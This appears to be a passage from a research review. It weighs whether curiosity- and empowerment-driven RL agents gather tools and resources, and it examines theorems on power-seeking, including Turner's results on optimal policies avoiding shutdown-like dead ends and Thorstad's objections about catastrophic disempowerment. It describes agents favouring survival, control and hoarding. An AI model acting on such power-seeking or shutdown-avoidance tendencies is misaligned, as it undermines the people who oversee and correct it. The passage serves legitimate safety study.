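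The value of a tool depends on its surroundings. An axe beside a tree gives 1 bit, because the agent can chop the tree down or leave it standing. In another world, a wand gives 2 bits from positions where the agent has time to destroy a boulder, a door, both or neither. A key gives 0 bits in a world without a door. A tin opener gives 0 bits in every world where the researchers placed one.

Their comparison of a key with an axe shows most clearly how empowerment differs from coverage. Either tool can get the agent through a locked door, and in front of the closed door each gives 1 bit of empowerment. After the agent opens the door with the key, it can still close and reopen the door, so the key still gives 1 bit. If the agent destroys the door with the axe, nothing more can happen to the door, and the axe gives 0. Coverage of the door's states is the same for both tools, because the agent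 sees the door in two states with either one.

Rasheed and colleagues then added object empowerment as a bonus to the task reward of a standard agent. Over ten runs per experiment, agents with the bonus learned faster than agents without it. But the researchers used the rules of each world to calculate which tool had the most influence over the object in the task. They based the bonus on that tool, so the agents did not have to work out which tool was useful.

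The experiments also had no reward-free agents and no comparison with RND or other novelty bonuses, which Rasheed and colleagues leave for future work. A simple test would place a reward-free RND agent in front of a locked door with the key and the axe within reach. If it sought only to see what was behind the door, it should have little reason to prefer the key, whereas an agent that sought to keep its options open should choose it.

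## Whether the results point to a general tendency to gain options and resources

The results so far are consistent with both a strong claim and a weak one. The strong claim is that exploring agents will gather resources and stay alive in most worlds, because tools, materials and time help with almost any search for new states. The weak claim is that an exploring agent gathers an item only if the item leads to states that its reward can distinguish and the agent discovers this. If only the weak claim is true, agents make pickaxes in Crafter as much because of how Crafter works and how its states are described as because they are exploring.

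Almost all the experiments used games with many locks and crafting recipes, where both claims predict much the same behaviour. Support for the strong claim therefore comes largely from mathematical arguments that power helps with most goals.

### A fork with a dead end

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a theorem on which most later work builds. A small graph gives the idea:

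A ← start → junction → B or C

An agent that goes left reaches A and stays there forever, while an agent that goes right can choose between B and C and then stays in the one it chose. Suppose the three end states give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step in some order, and the agent is patient enough to ignore rewards on the way. A gives the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and B or C does in the other four. Going right is therefore optimal for twice as many of these reward functions as going left.

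Turner and colleagues generalize this by comparing the futures available in each direction. Suppose the futures on the right include a copy of those on the left, with different states in the same arrangement. If the rewards of any reward function are then shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour going right as favour going left, under some conditions on how the two sides connect. Their phrase "most reward functions" refers to this count.

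They define the power of a state s as the average return that an optimal agent could get after leaving it, over a spread of reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the best possible return from s. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

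Death can be a dead end like A. In Pac-Man, the player reaches a single "game over" state by walking into a ghost, and thousands of other lasting situations by avoiding it, so for a patient agent most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost. Turner and colleagues also say that avoiding death in Atari games serves curiosity. But this part of the argument does not apply to the many reward-free agents whose return continued into the next life, because they could still reach those situations after dying.

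Even an optimal agent does not always go where it would have more power. Turner and colleagues give an example with random, independent rewards, in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to less power is optimal for two-thirds of the reward functions, because gaining the extra power takes a detour, as fetching a key usually does.

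### One objective instead of many

The theorem covers reward functions that assign a fixed reward to each state. State-visitation entropy falls outside this group because it depends on how the agent divides all of its time among states. Even if the theorem did cover entropy, a result that holds for most objectives might not hold for this one.

Part of the argument still carries over, because swapping the names of states does not change entropy. If the futures on the right include a relabelled copy of those on the left, the highest entropy available on the right must be at least as high as the highest on the left. Every rearrangement gives the same answer, so there is no need to count them. Turner and colleagues prove something similar for any distribution over reward functions that treats all states alike, showing that whatever holds for most rearrangements holds outright for that distribution.

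However, an agent that maximizes entropy can go in different directions in different episodes. In the fork, if episodes are long, an agent that always goes right can get at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while one that ends a third of its episodes in each of A, B and C gets log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The best policy therefore enters the dead end, A, in a third of its episodes, because the reward treats A like any other state. If A were a permanent death and the reward still counted it as a state, the agent would maximize its reward by dying in a third of its episodes.

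The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and the agents in the experiments were far from optimal. Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter with an example world. Going left leads to two end states, and half of the available actions lead to each. Going right leads to three end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomical number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has a power of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that has learned by acting at random will probably know both end states on the left but only one on the right. The best it can do with that knowledge is 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right, so it has more usable power on the side with fewer options.

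Crafter's exploring agents were in a similar position. A pickaxe gives access to most of the technology tree, but it is of little use to an agent that has hardly ever mined anything.

### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal and require only that a change of reward can redirect it. Suppose that every reward function that makes the agent choose from a small set of outcomes can be matched with n different rearrangements of it that make the agent choose from a larger set. If no rearrangement is matched twice, at least n times as many rearrangements lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

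The main example is the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, with rewards that depend only on the screen the agent sees at step 1,000. A player who has left the room could be seeing any of far more screens than a player still inside, because more rooms, scores and inventories are possible. If 100 times as many screens require leaving as require staying, then at least 100 times as many ways of rearranging a reward's values among the screens make leaving optimal as make staying optimal. Leaving takes a key, so most of these rewards also give an optimal agent a reason to fetch one.

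This count has the same weakness as the entropy of an agent that collects pebbles. Some of the extra screens differ only in the score or the inventory, and a useless item would also add to the total if it appeared on the screen. The strength of the argument for leaving therefore depends on which screens are treated as different outcomes.

Whether the rewards attach to outcomes or to actions also matters. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a simplified version of the game with five actions, in which the player dies unless it presses "down" at the start. If each action has its own reward, four times as many rearrangements of the rewards favour some other action as favour "down", so the player usually dies. If the rewards attach to later outcomes instead, most rearrangements favour pressing "down" and surviving. Similarly, an agent that varies its button presses can behave very differently from one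 that varies the situations it reaches.

A learning agent must also be able to find the outcomes that its reward favours. DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the rewards for held items that Turner and Tadepalli consider. Changing those rewards therefore cannot redirect it to other rooms. They expect Go-Explore to be much easier to redirect, and speculate that better learning methods generally will be too.

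In this argument, exploration lets an agent pursue whatever its reward favours. An agent without a task reward is rewarded for exploration itself, and researchers do not redirect it by reassigning rewards among screens. The RND agents trained without a task reward did leave the first room, as the argument would suggest. But leaving was the only way to see other rooms, so their success is weak evidence for a tendency that extends beyond this game.

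### When power helps with any goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works with fewer assumptions about the world. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Its goals are a random assignment of values to outcomes, which stands for an observer's ignorance of what the agent wants. From each position, the agent can bring about some set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over the outcomes. Tarsney compares three ways in which one position can give more power than another:

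| The more powerful position offers | A random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the other position, and more | More often than the other |
| A set of lotteries that extends the other's in every direction | Almost certainly |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least as often as the other |

An example shows why the last kind of power predicts so little. The first option gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second option offers more choice, and one of its lotteries is the first option's with the probabilities of X and Y swapped. But Z always has the same probability, so the agent takes the first option if it prefers X to Y and the second if it prefers Y to X. An agent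 with random preferences therefore chooses each option half the time.

Survival usually gives an agent the kind of power in the table's first row, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly the same result as dying. Free information also gives this kind of power, since the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and other all-purpose resources may expand the set of lotteries the agent can choose from in every direction, although Tarsney says this requires quite a bit of idealization. An agent may even take risks to reach a more powerful position.

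A key that the agent could fetch and carry without giving anything up would also belong in the first row, because the agent could still do everything it could do without the key. The same reasoning applies to state-visitation entropy, since adding choices can never lower the best possible result. But the best result improves only if the new choices include something the objective rewards. For an exploring agent, that means states that count as distinct under its reward, which is the weak claim.

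Crafter comes close to this ideal because carrying items has no downside. But most choices close off some outcomes while opening others, as when an agent spends a single-use key or the last of its wood. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options, so predicting an agent's choice often requires knowing its goal. Tarsney expects power to better predict the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

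The model also assumes that the agent's values stay fixed. But a novelty bonus fades during training, so a key can be worth a detour early on and not later.

### Power as the goal itself

All these arguments treat power as a means to another goal. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent can also seek power directly. They imagine an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, one where it has many possible actions and one where it has few. An agent that values only external reward might be indifferent, but an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the region where it has more control.

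If empowerment is the agent's reward, this is true almost by definition. Salge and colleagues' block-world agent, which picked up a block to cross a stream of lava, is a good example. But Hayashi and Takahashi make a broader claim about Self-AIXI, an idealized agent that learns partly by predicting its own actions. They rewrite part of its objective as

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D(π* ‖ ζ),

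where D measures how far the agent's current policy ζ is from the optimal policy π*. As the agent learns, D shrinks to zero and the left-hand side rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal learner ends up maximizing empowerment.

The equation does not establish this. Its left-hand side is an estimate that approaches the empowerment of the agent's situation from below, and learning can make that estimate exact without moving the agent to a situation where it has more control. The work is also purely theoretical, and assumes unlimited computing power and an agent that assigns the true world a nonzero probability from the start.

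Hayashi and Takahashi treat empowerment and curiosity as closely linked, since both are supposed to reduce uncertainty. Viteri and colleagues show that the two can conflict. In their toy machine, where inspecting the alarm turns off the display for good, an agent that keeps the display on can choose which digit it shows, which gives 1 bit of empowerment on every second step. If the agent inspects with probability s, its average empowerment is

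(1 − s)/2 bits per step,

so the best policy never inspects. The agent keeps control of the display and gives up the only chance to find out at the start whether the alarm will ring.

This agent arguably kept its options open, as Hayashi and Takahashi predict, but those options were only digits on a display. Over a given number of steps, a display gives as much empowerment as a tool that offers the same number of outcomes. Seeking empowerment is therefore literally seeking power, but it need not lead to resources. The result also does not extend to every intrinsic reward, because an agent that maximizes information gain about the machine always inspects it at any discount factor below 1.

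### An agent that maximizes entropy by standing still

Viteri and colleagues' three-state world is a harder case for the strong claim because it concerns state-visitation entropy itself. From the starting state, the agent can test or gamble. Testing leads to one of two end states, and an unknown fact about the world determines which. Gambling leads to either end state with equal probability. The agent stays in the end state whatever it does next. If it tests with probability p, its entropy is

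H = h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2),

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always tests gets about 0.08 bits, and one that never tests gets about 1.07 bits, the maximum. The best policy therefore gambles, learns nothing about the world and spends the rest of the run in one state. Its entropy is high only because different runs end in different places.

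The best reply is that this world contains nothing to gain. The agent is stuck after one move whichever action it takes, so it has not given up any tools or options. It has given up information, which Tarsney counts as a form of power, but it could not have used that information in any later choice. If testing also let the agent move on to any of eight further states, the policy with the highest entropy would test in about 80% of runs, given a discount factor close to 1.

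This reply supports the weak claim better than the strong one. An agent that maximizes entropy chooses the test when the test opens new states, but avoids it when gambling gives more variety. The maximum occupancy principle has a similar weakness. In a related world with five states, where one action is informative and the other leads to a random outcome, the best policy under this principle chooses the informative action only a third of the time.

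These results concern exact optima, and Viteri and colleagues make no claim about what agents do in training. An agent can move around Crafter or Montezuma's Revenge for thousands of steps, so it would miss most of the available variety by standing still. The three-state world is a counterexample to a universal rule about entropy, but it gives little evidence of how often such worlds occur.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

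In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that arguments about power often conflate several claims. Agents may not pursue something even if it is useful for many goals. And even if they do, they may not pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity, as arguments about catastrophic risk require. Money is useful for most people's goals, for example, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people and the law.

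Agents exploring without a task reward did not reliably acquire items that would have let them reach many new states. The curiosity agent in Montezuma's Revenge almost never picked up the first-room key, and RND and Plan2Explore rarely made a pickaxe in Crafter.

This gap has a different cause from the one Thorstad describes. People don't rob banks because they have competing values, while the exploring agents hardly ever learned to make a pickaxe or mine with it. A defender of the strong claim can reply that better learning would close the gap, and that an agent with only an exploration reward has no competing values to hold it back. Agents trained on Crafter's task reward now mine regularly, so current methods can learn the skill. But having a single aim does not guarantee that an agent will gather resources, because an agent that only explores also has no other goal to draw it away from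 a television with endless channels.

Thorstad also questions whether counting the ways an agent's rewards could be rearranged can predict its behaviour, since an agent acts on the values it has. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her does not have that preference merely by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it does not make the person more likely to commit one.

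This objection is weaker against state-visitation entropy than against the original theorem. The formula is known and treats all states alike, so nobody has to guess which values the agent might have ended up with. But because the formula treats all states alike, another of Thorstad's objections applies to the agent.

Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it, by the same counting argument that made them favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad says that defenders of the theorem must either accept that agents would enter Dreamland, which makes the danger easy to avoid, or say that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, which means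 that counting states is not a good guide to which options agents will choose.

An agent that maximizes entropy would enter Dreamland. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, the rest of the world has 10, and the agent can move freely within whichever part it enters. Over many long episodes, it would maximize entropy by spending 100/110, or about 91%, of its time in Dreamland. If its state description treated all of Dreamland as one state, that share would fall to 1/11, or about 9%. The agent would then spend about ten times as much time among any tools and materials outside Dreamland, even though the world would be the same.

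Single-player games cannot test whether agents would pursue resources at others' expense, but they could show whether an agent hoards. Thorstad cites an experiment on an agent trained to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, the agent collected them and ignored the chests. This agent had a task reward, and Thorstad considers such simple systems a poor guide to more capable ones. Still, the experiment shows that training can lead an agent to collect for its own sake an item meant for unlocking something else, which the theorems about useful means do not cover. The RND agent that failed to save its keys in Montezuma's Revenge showed no sign of this.
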